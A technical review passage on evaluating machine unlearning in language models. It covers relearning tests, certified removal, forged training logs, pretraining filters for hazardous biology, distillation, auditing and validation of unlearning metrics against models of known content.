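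In each case, T contained 628 questions and V contained 157. The researchers applied the unlearning methods to plain sentences, such as "Aidan Li was born in 1965", but used four-option multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing. They did this because unlearning should remove a fact and not just one way of expressing it.

The researchers tested RMU and two other unlearning methods. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, and the other method trains the model on incorrect answers. In the main comparison, they used only settings that lowered accuracy on retained knowledge by at most 5%.

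Their measure of success is the recovery rate:

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after training on T).

Both models receive the same training because practice with multiple-choice questions might change any model's accuracy. The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods on all three datasets of pretraining knowledge. One of the methods was RMU, and linear probes had found little knowledge in its models.

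The recovery rate doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scores 60% on V, a recovery rate of 88% means the unlearned model scores 52.8%. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the unlearned model has regained 79% of the original model's margin over chance. A model without any of the facts would still have a recovery rate of about 42%.

The result holds even when unlearning is strong. Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the Years dataset so strongly that accuracy on retained knowledge fell to 25%, and retraining on T still brought back most of the accuracy on V. They also recovered most of the lost accuracy from the RMU-treated Zephyr model that Li and colleagues published, so the result doesn't depend on Deeb and Roger's own version of RMU.

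### Facts added by fine-tuning

The results were different for the random birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had taught the model themselves. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on incorrect answers had rates below 35%. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. They warn that benchmarks built on fine-tuned facts may make unlearning look more robust than it would be for knowledge from pretraining. TOFU is one such benchmark, since a model has to learn its facts about invented authors before it can unlearn them.

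An earlier version of the experiment reached the opposite conclusion. In that version, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining on T recovered the information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, the researchers replaced them, and most of the recovery after these two methods disappeared. A few facts that were not independent were apparently enough to reverse the result.

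A low recovery rate could mean that the birthdays were gone or that the test had failed to find them. Deeb and Roger therefore built a model that they knew contained the facts. They trained only the first half of its layers on the birthdays until the model reached 98% accuracy. They then froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, so the first half still stored the facts.

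Deeb and Roger also made the hiding selective, because hiding every birthday might be too easy to reverse. The retain set contained other random birthdays, so the model had to hide some people's birth years while still giving others'. After unlearning, its accuracy was 35% on the hidden birthdays and 82% on the retained ones. Retraining on T quickly raised accuracy on the hidden birthdays to 83%. The test can therefore find facts hidden for some people but not others, at least when half the network hides what the other half has stored. Deeb and Roger don't claim that this applies to knowledge hidden in more natural ways.

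They also ran the test on RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning. After an extensive search over training settings, they reached an accuracy as high as training the original model on T gave. A shorter search might have missed this, because a method that slows training can keep a relearning test from recovering knowledge the model still has.

Later studies have also found that unlearning is easy to reverse, though their designs often provide weaker evidence about what was in the weights. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that RMU, ELM and its own method all failed to withstand retraining. Its own method held up best when the retraining text was general, but failed when the text was related to the forgotten subject. Related text can teach the model the answers, and the only control was the original model, so the results don't show how much of the recovery came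 from knowledge left in the weights.

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports that, in 50 runs, unlearning mostly survived later retraining if it occurred before the model's loss on retained data had risen by 0.1%. Retraining could usually reverse any unlearning after that point. One possible explanation is that when a method damages a model broadly, some of the drop in its score on the forget set comes from that damage, which retraining repairs.

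### When higher accuracy does not reveal stored knowledge

Deeb and Roger's argument depends on the facts in T not helping a model answer questions about those in V. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a similar assumption on TOFU in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They used Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model that could not have learned about the invented authors because it came out before TOFU. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions based on TOFU, trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them, and tested it on others. Its accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly.

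Phi-1.5 had no stored knowledge to recover, so the training questions must have helped it answer the others. Feng and colleagues attribute this to spurious correlations in TOFU. For example, a model might learn what the correct options tend to look like. The dataset also has ten questions per author, so training on some of an author's questions could help the model answer the rest, unless the split keeps each author's questions together. An evaluator who saw the same rise in an unlearned model could easily mistake it for recovered knowledge.

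Feng and colleagues found a second problem with the format of the data. They took one model that had unlearned hazardous biology from multiple-choice questions and another that had unlearned it from longer texts, and retrained each on both formats. The models tended to recover with fewer examples when the retraining data had the same format as the unlearning data. Retrained models returned to about the original model's accuracy when the researchers took the most probable letter (A, B, C or D) as the answer, but they recovered less well, especially those treated with NPO, when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answers' full text.

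Feng and colleagues also apply this argument to prompts. An earlier attack had found a 100-token prefix that restored nearly 55% accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. They calculate that 100 tokens can hold about 1,500 bits, while the answers to 55% of roughly 1,300 four-option questions take about 1,430, so the prefix could in principle contain the answers. To show that a prefix can add knowledge, they trained a small Llama model on the test questions and used it to find a prefix. This prefix raised the accuracy of the ordinary Llama model, which had not been trained on the questions, from 39.9% to 53.8%.

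A prefix can contain only information that was available to whoever made it, so the comparison of bits is less worrying than it looks. The earlier attack used fewer than ten questions, which could not supply the answers to the other 1,300. But its search also used the model from before unlearning, which had the answers. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, the answers were available from the model they had trained on the test. An evaluator should therefore check what information went into a test as well as how much the test could carry.

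By that standard, Deeb and Roger's design answers the first objection for the random birthdays. They took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays and trained it on T. Its highest accuracy on V was 31.2%, which is slightly above chance, as expected for the best of many training settings. The facts in T therefore taught it almost nothing about V, so the questions' style can't explain the 83% accuracy in the test on hidden birthdays.

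The objection does apply to the pretraining datasets, because Deeb and Roger had no version of Llama 3 that had never seen the facts. They chose facts that seem unrelated, but the questions could still share cues, such as correct options that are longer or more specific. Suppose a model could score 45% after training on T by using only these cues, and the original model scored 60%. An unlearning method that removed every fact would then have a recovery rate of 75%. The reported rates of 88% or more are evidence that much of the knowledge remained, but without a control they don't show how much.

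The objection about format weakens tests that fail to recover knowledge more than tests that succeed. If a model can pick the correct letters for facts that nothing in the test could have taught it, its weights contain information about those facts, even if it can't write the answers out. Deeb and Roger measured only multiple-choice accuracy, so their results have the same limitation. The facts they recovered were present in some form, but a person who wanted written instructions might not be able to get them from the model.

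Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators limit and disclose how much information a test could add to the model, and measure leakage in several formats. Testing on facts independent of the training data, with a control model that never learned them, would meet the first recommendation better than limiting the number of training examples, because even a long training run can't teach facts that its data don't contain. But many kinds of knowledge can't be divided into independent facts. Deeb and Roger give the example of coding, where practising on some problems improves performance on others, so their test can't show whether a model has unlearned how to program.

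### Sentence structure and topic

Retraining may also fail to recover knowledge because the retraining data was poorly chosen. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, reported that recovery seemed to depend on how closely the retraining text related to the forgotten subject. For a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, the most relevant text described the characters, less relevant text covered wizards and magic in general, and the least relevant was meaningless filler.

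Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found a flaw in this comparison. The sets of text had different sizes, and the benchmark measured recovery after one pass through each, so the model trained for more steps on the larger sets. When they allowed every set the same number of steps and recorded the highest recovery along the way, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. In the Harry Potter case, even the filler led to about as much recovery as the descriptions of the characters.

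They then used TOFU to separate the effect of topic from that of sentence structure. The models had to unlearn ten authors. After retraining, they were tested on whether they could again give an author's exact full name when asked, for example, who the author born in Kuwait City on a particular date was. One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other used the same wording as the test to ask for the full names of different authors.

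Retraining on questions with the same wording consistently brought back more of the forgotten names. In one case, after 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, even long retraining on questions about the same authors recovered nothing, while retraining on similarly worded questions about other people restored names within a few steps. This is good evidence that the names were still in the weights, because the retraining questions were about other people and a model would be very unlikely to guess an invented full name from a birthplace and a date.

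Yoon and colleagues explain the effect by comparing two parts of each test answer, the stock phrase that begins it, such as "The full name of the author is", and the name that follows. Unlearning made the stock phrase much less likely but had a smaller effect on the name. Training on the same phrase with other names restored the phrase, and the forgotten names came back with it.

When the researchers rewrote the forget questions in many ways before unlearning, unlearning affected the phrase and the name about equally. After 50 steps of this unlearning, retraining on similarly worded questions no longer brought the names back. Recovery had depended on a match between the retraining questions and the forget set, and rewriting the questions removed that match. The names may have been gone, or the model may have been suppressing them in a way that this kind of retraining couldn't reverse.

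These results also complicate the contrast between pretraining and fine-tuning, because facts added by fine-tuning are not always easy to remove. TOFU's facts about fictional authors were added by fine-tuning. They came back after retraining in this study, and Xiang and colleagues recovered them without retraining by shifting the models' hidden states. The birthdays in Deeb and Roger's study may have resisted recovery for several reasons, including the particular methods and the use of more than one wording for each fact during unlearning.

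### What recovery and failed recovery show

When a model recovers facts that the test could not have taught it, the amount of recovery gives a lower bound on the information in its weights. With four equally likely options and an error rate e, the version of Fano's inequality for four options gives at least

2 − h(e) − e log₂ 3

bits per fact, with h(e) as in the two-option version. In Deeb and Roger's model with hidden birthdays, the accuracy of 35% before retraining implies only 0.04 bits per fact. The 83% after retraining implies 1.07 bits, out of the two bits needed to pick the correct option every time. The 31.2% of the model that never saw the birthdays implies 0.01 bits.

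Random facts also let an evaluator work with a single model, trained on only one of the possible sets of facts. Each birth year is drawn independently, so a model trained on hundreds of them provides hundreds of small experiments. Historical dates don't allow the same calculation, because they weren't drawn at random and a model can partly guess them from other knowledge.

Failure to recover knowledge puts no upper bound on how much remains, even if T and V are independent and the retraining is thorough. Stone and Jupp (2008), in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, proved that in simple linear networks, relearning some associations improves performance on the others if random noise has shifted the weights, but worsens it if all the weights have shrunk towards zero.

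Relearning one forgotten association can make the answer to another worse, as a network with two weights shows. The network multiplies each of two input numbers by its weight and adds the results. After training, its weights are (1, −2), so it outputs 1 for the input (1, 0) and −1 for the input (0.6, 0.8). Forgetting then halves both weights, to (0.5, −1), and the output for the second input becomes −0.5. Relearning the first association changes only the first weight, giving (1, −1). The output for the second input is then −0.2, which is further from −1 than it was before relearning.

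If the correct answer to the second input had been 1, the same relearning would have helped. But if each answer is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the average squared error on the second association rises from 0.25 to 0.34. An evaluator who trained on T and tested V would see performance on V worsen and might conclude that the knowledge was gone, although doubling both weights would restore it perfectly.

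## Evidence from how a model was trained

Probes and retraining tests can detect information in a finished model, but a negative result does not put an upper limit on how much remains. A developer who knows what went into the model may be able to set that limit without examining the weights. Training computes the weights θ from a dataset D and some random choices. If D is independent of a fact Y, the weights are too, because processing cannot add information: I(θ;Y) ≤ I(D;Y) = 0. In the World Health Organization example, nobody can recover the founding year from a model trained only on text that would read the same in both worlds.

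To use this argument, the developer has to show that the training data were independent of the fact, and an outsider has to believe the developer's account of the training.

### Exact unlearning

If a model has already learned from the forget set, the developer can delete that set and retrain the model from scratch on the remaining data. This achieves retraining equivalence by definition, and *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) uses retraining as the baseline. The paper defines an unlearning algorithm as a model update plus a certificate that the update works, and says that experimental results are not a sufficient certificate.

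Some simple models allow exact unlearning without retraining. Xue and colleagues describe a method for algorithms that use only a few sums computed from the data. For example, if a spam filter uses only counts of the words in past messages, a developer can remove a message by subtracting its words from the counts.

For neural networks, the best-known shortcut is sharded training, or SISA. The developer splits the data into separate shards, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. With 20 shards, this takes about a twentieth of the work of retraining them all.

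The saving disappears when the forget set is large. If the records are scattered at random over 20 shards, deleting 20 records affects 64% of the shards on average, and deleting 100 affects more than 99%. The collection of hazardous biology papers that accompanies WMDP has 24,453 documents. A developer could put them all in one shard only by identifying them before training, and could then leave them out instead. With 20 shards, each model also learns from only 5% of the data, which would seriously handicap a language model.

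### Certified removal

Certified removal allows a small difference from retraining and proves a limit on it. In the standard definition, introduced by Guo and colleagues in 2019, A is the training algorithm, D the dataset, F the forget set and U the removal procedure. For every set T of possible weights,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(U(A(D), D, F) in T) / P(A(D without F) in T) ≤ e^ε.

If ε is 0, removal is exact. If ε is 0.1, no outcome is more than about 10.5% more likely under removal than under retraining, or the reverse. If the two are equally likely to have produced the weights, someone who sees the weights can guess which one did with at most 52.5% accuracy.

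This gives an upper bound on the information left in the weights, which a failed probe cannot provide. Suppose that only the forget set depends on whether the founding year is 1948 or 1949. Retraining without the forget set then produces the same distribution of weights for either year. For each year, the distribution after removal is within a factor of e^ε of the retrained one, so the two distributions after removal are within a factor of e^(2ε) of each other. With ε at 0.1, nobody could guess the year from the weights with more than 55% accuracy, and the weights contain at most 0.007 bits about it.

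The proofs rely on knowing what weights retraining would have produced. Suppose a model has one weight w, and training minimizes the sum of ½(w − x)² over the data points 1, 2 and 6. The best w is their mean, 3. To remove the 6, the developer uses the slope g of that point's loss, which is 3 − 6 = −3, and the curvature H of the remaining loss, which is 2. The update w + g/H gives 1.5, exactly the mean of 1 and 2. For logistic regression, the curvature changes as the weights move, so this update (a Newton step) only approximates the new optimum. The developer therefore adds enough random noise during training to hide the remaining error.

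Using a Newton step to remove the influence of data works for models whose loss has a single minimum, such as linear and logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. It also works for a linear classifier on top of a frozen network, as long as the network was never trained on the data to be removed. A deep network's loss has many minima, and the one that training reaches depends on the random starting weights and the order of the data. A Newton step is therefore not guaranteed to reach the same weights as retraining. For a model with eight billion weights, the full matrix of curvatures would also have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) likewise gives scale and non-convexity as the reasons exact unlearning is impractical for large language models.

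Differential privacy can limit the influence of each record, even in a deep network, by adding noise to every training step. It can satisfy the definition for one record without any removal step, but the guarantee weakens with each additional record it has to cover. If ε is 0.1 for one document, the general bound on ε for 24,453 documents is about 2,445. This allows the probabilities to differ by a factor of about e^2,445, which guarantees nothing in practice.

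### The same weights from different data

A certificate describes a procedure, so someone still has to check that the developer followed it. Thudi and colleagues argue that the finished weights are not enough to check this, and that ordinary training logs may not be either.

Networks usually learn from small batches of examples, and each training step changes the weights by the average of the updates computed from the examples in the batch. A developer can log the weights and the batch at each step. An auditor can then repeat any step and check that it leads to the next recorded weights, allowing for small rounding differences between computers. However, different batches can produce almost the same average update. A developer could therefore hide the use of a record by replacing each logged batch that contained it with another that gives nearly the same update. The altered log would still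 end at the original weights but no longer contain the record.

Thudi and colleagues prove that such replacements exist when both datasets come from the same distribution and the batches are large enough, because the average updates of large batches all approach the same value. In their test on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, replacement steps with batches of 1,000 images produced weights that differed from the recorded ones by only about 10⁻⁶. They conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure, and that a developer can make it auditable only by using an algorithm designed for outside inspection.

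Later work suggests that a careful auditor would detect existing forgeries. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that the errors in these forgeries are often several orders of magnitude larger than the differences that arise when someone honestly repeats a training step. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) supports this with a theoretical analysis of the limits of forging. Better forgeries remain possible, so the argument still holds in principle.

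The argument is weaker for whole bodies of knowledge, because a dataset with all its virology removed has a different distribution from the original. Suppose a fraction q of the original text is virology. Let μ_v be the average update from virology and μ_r the average update from everything else. The average update is then (1 − q)μ_r + qμ_v on the original data and μ_r on the filtered data, a difference of q(μ_v − μ_r). Larger batches reduce random variation but not this difference. A developer might still find unusual batches that eliminate it, but the theorem doesn't show that they exist.

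Forging a log also doesn't remove the knowledge from the model, so an auditor may still find it there. A model honestly trained on data without the randomly chosen birth years of hundreds of invented people would almost never be able to give those years. If the audited model can give them, the auditor can reject the log, however small the log's errors are.

For hazardous knowledge, it also matters less which particular documents the developer used than whether the model knows what they said.

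### Filtering hazardous biology before training

If a developer removes hazardous documents before training, the model has nothing to unlearn afterwards. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each.

Their filter has two stages. They used a language model to extract key terms from the 24,453 WMDP documents, and flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms. They then used a small classifier, trained on 198,184 labeled documents, to identify which flagged documents were about the hazardous subjects. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. The two-stage filter took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

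A model can score 46% on the original WMDP biology questions by always choosing the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options together and has to assign a high probability to the right answer. On this version, the filtered models scored about the same as chance. They did no worse than the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

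O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on the hazardous-biology documents for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models protected by the best methods applied after training. The comparison method, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's hidden states when the model reads hazardous text.

Training on ordinary Wikipedia text gave clearer evidence about what the weights contained. The circuit-broken model quickly regained its hazardous knowledge, which the Wikipedia text is unlikely to have taught it. The filtered models did not improve. We would expect these results if circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge and filtering had kept most of it out.

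Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract, because they had learned to read scientific text from the rest of their training data. Adding circuit breaking made the models fail on these questions, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

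### Newer results on filtering

A mostly harmless document can contain a few hazardous sentences, so Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, a model trained without the medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

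Rathi and Radford also trained linear probes to tell medical tokens from others. The probes worked almost as well on the filtered models as on the unfiltered one, even though the filtered models scored about at chance on two medical exams. As with the image classifiers that had never seen an airplane, a successful probe for a topic doesn't show that a model knows facts about it.

The resistance of filtered models depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model needed 100,000 tokens of medical text to catch up, compared with 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted medical papers, which probably improves as soon as the model picks up their vocabulary and style. *Deep Ignorance* measured whether the model could answer questions. The studies also used different subjects, filters and model sizes, so neither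 number is a general measure of how much protection filtering gives.

### What filters leave behind

A filtered model is a retain-only model only with respect to the documents that the filter caught. If 1% of a 500-billion-token dataset is hazardous and the filter catches 99% of it, the model will still train on 50 million hazardous tokens. In *Deep Ignorance*, the 91.58% of documents that the key terms didn't flag went into training without further review, so a relevant document that used different terms would have passed. Glarou and Jaggi warn that classifier errors can also affect the evaluation. They used the same classifier to filter the training data and to choose some of the test documents, so the filter and those test documents could miss the same parts of medicine. They therefore also tested their models on outside datasets.

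A model can learn from even short passages. Rathi and Radford point to GPT-2, which learned some basic French from French phrases in its English training documents. Stricter filtering catches more of these passages but also removes more useful text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities, but lists cost, filtering errors and damage to dataset quality as obstacles.

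Removing every hazardous document from the training data does not guarantee fact independence, because a model may be able to work out part of a hazardous method from ordinary biology. The bound I(D;Y) = 0 requires that nothing in the remaining text depends on the fact. This is plausible for a random birthday, but much less so for a scientific result that follows from other results. For such a result, training records can show which documents the developer left out, but not how much the model could infer without them.

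### Distilling an unlearned model into a new one

Retraining from scratch on filtered data requires classifying the whole dataset. Distillation, in which a new "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher", may avoid this. Lee, Foote and colleagues tested whether a student can copy an unlearned model's useful abilities without copying the knowledge hidden in its weights.

The researchers first showed that matching a retain-only model's outputs is not enough to show that information has been removed. They trained a small model on English and Korean text, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one in both languages until their outputs were almost the same. When they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A student that started from random weights and imitated the same English-only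 model learned Korean about as slowly as its teacher. Relearning speed can mislead, but the two imitators had the same architecture and nearly the same outputs, so the difference must have come from the weights the formerly bilingual model had kept. It doesn't show how much Korean those weights still contained.

In practice, a developer has no English-only model to imitate, so Lee, Foote and colleagues used unlearned models as teachers instead. Students with random starting weights resisted relearning far better than their teachers, and in some cases almost as well as a model trained on filtered data. The result depended on how well the teacher had unlearned.

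A student that starts from random weights can learn a fact only from its teacher's outputs or from the texts used for distillation. If the texts are independent of the fact, the student can contain no more information about it than the teacher's outputs on those texts do. This upper bound doesn't apply to these experiments, because the texts included the Korean documents, which Lee, Foote and colleagues left in so that nobody would have to label the whole dataset. The teacher's outputs may also reveal more than its most likely answer does, since the student learns from the probability of every possible next token.

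To save computation, they also tried starting the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

θ_start = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN,

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the old weights to replace, and β sets the strength of the noise. At its strongest setting, this matched the resistance of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the computation, and required labels for only 0.01% of the data.

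The results on WMDP were weaker. The method made a model with two billion parameters more resistant to relearning, but its score on a test of general knowledge was 4.88% lower, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they distilled for too short a time, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training. They also set α to 0.25 and β to 0, which multiplies every weight by 0.75 and adds no noise. This step removes no information, because dividing by 0.75 restores the original weights. Only the brief distillation that followed could have removed any, so the experiment is evidence that the model resists relearning, but not that the information is gone.

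### An auditor who doubts the provider

All of this evidence depends on records that the developer controls, and developers publish few of them. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies had mentioned filtering their training data for harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. A more recent example is the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which lists the kinds of content its filters targeted, such as personal data and sexual material, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for the future. Developers can have good reasons to withhold details. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but not the documents they had filtered out, because releasing a collection of hazardous text would be dangerous.

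Cryptography may let a developer prove some claims without revealing the data. A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a computation correctly while keeping its inputs secret. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies such proofs to unlearning and adds protections against forged logs. It uses verifiable randomness to choose the batches, so the developer cannot pick convenient ones. It also flags examples whose updates are suspiciously similar to those of the deleted data. Such a proof can show that a developer trained on a particular dataset, but it can show that the dataset contained no hazardous facts only as judged by some filter, which will make mistakes.

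An auditor who has no training records can still compare the model before and after unlearning. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) shows that providers who left the model's internal representations unchanged could pass three output-based tests about 97% of the time. Zhou and colleagues propose checking instead whether the hidden states for the forgotten data changed more than those for similar retained data. Their test rejected more than 99% of the deceptive submissions. It accepted about 99% of genuine unlearning for requests to forget a whole class of images, and about 95% for requests to forget individual images.

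The test assumes that the auditor can run both models in a trusted system that reports their true hidden states. Zhou and colleagues tried it only on image classifiers. When they carried out only 75% of an unlearning request, the test still accepted the result 84% of the time for classes and 65% for individual images. A change in the hidden states also doesn't prove that the information is gone, since an unlearning method can rearrange them and leave the knowledge recoverable. The test cannot check a developer's claim to have filtered the data before training, because there is no earlier model to compare.

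## Checking the tests on models whose contents are known

A removal test can miss information that a model still holds, or report information that the model never held. In examples from earlier sections, logistic regression missed a suppressed feature that boosted trees found, and a linear probe recognized airplanes using a network that was never trained on them. An evaluator can estimate how often a test makes each error by running it on many models known to hold the information and many known to lack it.

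### OpenUnlearning's 60 models

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, tested 12 common measures of unlearning on models whose contents were known. They fine-tuned 60 copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. All 60 were trained on the 90% of TOFU that would normally be the retain set. Thirty were also trained on the other 400 questions and answers, in the original wording, in paraphrase or as biographies. Of the other 30, some got no additional data, some got wrong answers to the same 400 questions, and some got biographies of celebrities. Because the models with wrong answers were trained on the same questions, a metric can't succeed just by detecting that a model has been trained on them.

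A metric's faithfulness is its AUROC, which here is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen informed model above a randomly chosen uninformed one. The table shows the best and worst of the 12 metrics overall, and four others.

| Metric | What it measures | Faithfulness | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | How little of the answer the model must see before it completes the rest exactly | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
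| Exact memorization | Share of the answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | Probability of the right answer compared with a similar wrong one | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrased probability | Probability of the right answer in other words | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | Word overlap between the model's answer and the right one | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
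| Min-K++ | Whether the text looks like training data | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

Thirty models of each kind make 900 pairs. The truth ratio puts about 45 of them in the wrong order, and paraphrased probability about 260. The AUROC doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms. A metric could reach 0.95 by missing one informed model in 20 with no false alarms, or by flagging one uninformed model in 20 with no misses. For a developer about to release a model that has unlearned hazardous biology, a miss is much worse than a false alarm. Thirty models are also too few to show that misses are rare. Even if a test detected all 30 informed models, its true miss rate could be almost 10% at 95% confidence.

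A bigger problem is that the informed models don't hide anything. Faithfulness measures how well a metric detects knowledge that a model openly uses, while an evaluator of unlearning worries about knowledge that the model has stopped using. Deeb and Roger's model, which stored birthdays in its first half and hid them with its second half, would have been a harder test.

The robustness score partly addresses this. Dorna and colleagues took about 400 models treated with eight unlearning methods and changed them in two ways. They rounded the weights to four bits (quantization), and they retrained the models for one pass through the forget set. A metric lost points if it detected more knowledge after quantization, which can't add any, or if its score rose faster during retraining than it did for a retain-only model. They excluded models that lost more than 20% of their general usefulness and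 models that the metric did not initially classify as unlearned.

But nobody knows what those 400 models contain, so the robustness score measures whether a metric's result holds up under another test, not how often the metric is wrong. One of the two tests is relearning speed, which is an unreliable guide to what a model contains. The researchers also tried a third test, attaching a decoder from a retain-only model to layer 11 of 16. The decoder found so little in any model that 11 of the 12 metrics scored at least 0.99, and the researchers left this test out of the ranking.

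### Networks with readable weights

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* avoids this uncertainty by using networks so small that their stored knowledge can be read from the weights. Each network receives a list of true-or-false variables and outputs whether they satisfy a formula such as "(a and b and c and d) or (e and f and g and h)". Each bracketed group is a clause, which the study treats as one piece of knowledge. After training, certain neurons in the first layer have clearly positive weights on the variables of a particular clause, while other neurons suppress false detections.

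The researchers removed a clause in three ways. The first was gradient ascent. The second, called a task vector, was to train a copy of the network to detect the clause better and then move the original weights in the opposite direction. The third was to distill the network into a new one with random starting weights, using only the other clauses. They tuned each method on one formula until the network never detected the target clause but still detected the others, so all three methods succeeded when judged by outputs alone.

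The table shows the results of examining the weights and of two kinds of retraining, for formulas whose clauses share no variables. Recovery means detecting the target clause 80% of the time within 60 steps. A change of 0 means the weights for the clause still point in the same direction, and a change of 1 means their new direction is unrelated to the old one.

| Method | Change in the clause's weights | Median steps to recover, trained on the target clause | Networks that recovered, trained on other clauses |
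|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 to 0.002 | 7 | 46% |
| Task vector | 0.004 to 0.017 | 10 | 83% |
| Distillation | 0.989 to 1.013 | 17 | 0% |

Gradient ascent and task vectors left the clause almost intact, but the output test missed it in both cases. Retraining on the target clause restored it in every network, including the distilled ones, because the networks learned it from the training examples. An evaluator who treated any recovery as proof of retention would have wrongly concluded that every distilled network had retained the clause.

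Retraining on the other clauses could not teach the target, and it raised no false alarms here. But it missed 54% of the networks treated with gradient ascent and 17% of those treated with task vectors, although their weights still held the clause. When clauses shared variables, these misses fell to 17% and 0%, but 6% of the distilled networks recovered the target. They may have learned part of it from the shared variables.

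The weights are weaker evidence for the distilled networks than they appear from the numbers. A network that starts from random weights will usually store its clauses in different neurons, so its weights would look unrelated to the original's even for a clause it has learned well. The fact that the new network never trained on the target clause is better evidence that the clause is gone.

### Copying hidden states between models

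Nobody can yet read facts from a language model's weights in this way, but activation patching offers an indirect check. An evaluator runs the same text through two models, copies a hidden state from one into the same place in the other, and lets the second model's remaining layers finish the computation. Unlike a probe, the second model needs no extra training, because its layers already turn such hidden states into answers.

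*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) scores how deeply a method has removed a fact, using three models: the original, a retain-only model and the unlearned model.

1. They copy a layer's hidden states from the retain-only model into the original and measure how far the log-probability of the correct answer drops. A large drop means that the original's own states at that layer carried something the retain-only model lacks.
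2. They repeat this with hidden states from the unlearned model.
3. They divide the second drop by the first and limit the result to between 0 and 1.

If the retain-only states lower the log-probability by 2 nats and the unlearned states lower it by 0.5, the layer scores 0.25, so most of the knowledge is still there. The final score averages over layers, giving more weight to those where the retain-only states cause a larger drop and ignoring those where that drop is 0.05 or less. The measurement covers only the words that state the fact, such as an author's name, not the stock phrases around them.

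The researchers checked the score on models that had never seen 10% or 50% of the forget set. The one-billion-parameter models scored 0.15 and 0.50, and the eight-billion-parameter models scored 0.10 and 0.46. The original model and the retain-only model score about 0 and 1, but this follows from the score's definition.

The researchers also repeated Dorna and colleagues' evaluation with 20 metrics. Patching had the highest faithfulness, at 0.971, which means about 26 of 900 pairs were ordered wrongly. A threshold of 0.77 on the patching score best separated informed from uninformed models. The researchers applied it to the version of each of eight unlearning methods that did best on the usual criteria, and six fell below it. Extraction strength kept its high overall score here, at 0.88, but a version of ROUGE that uses paraphrased answers fell from 0.72 to 0.21. The researchers had used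 a different set of unlearned models and a formula that also penalizes a metric for falling after quantization, so rankings of metrics depend on such choices.

An average can hide large differences between facts. One model, trained to reply "I don't know", scored 0.62 on yes-or-no questions but less than 0.05 on names, titles and descriptions.

Patching can find knowledge that the logit lens, a simpler method, misses. The logit lens applies the model's final decoder to an earlier hidden state. For a model that had unlearned that an author wrote historical fiction, the logit lens gave an erasure score of 0.80, while patching gave 0.21. Lee, Kim and Jo explain that unlearning can shift hidden states so that a fixed decoder no longer decodes them correctly, while the original model's later layers can still turn them into the answer.

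Those later layers are also a weakness, because the original model contains the fact. *TULIP* (2026) points out that a receiving model that already contains a fact may produce it without getting it from the copied state, so a successful patch doesn't show that the state carried the fact. The comparison with the retain-only model removes some of this effect but perhaps not all. An unlearned state might identify the author in a form that lets the original model retrieve the genre, without containing the genre itself. *TULIP* avoids the problem by copying hidden states into a model that never learned the fact. If that model then gives the answer, the answer must have come from the copied state.

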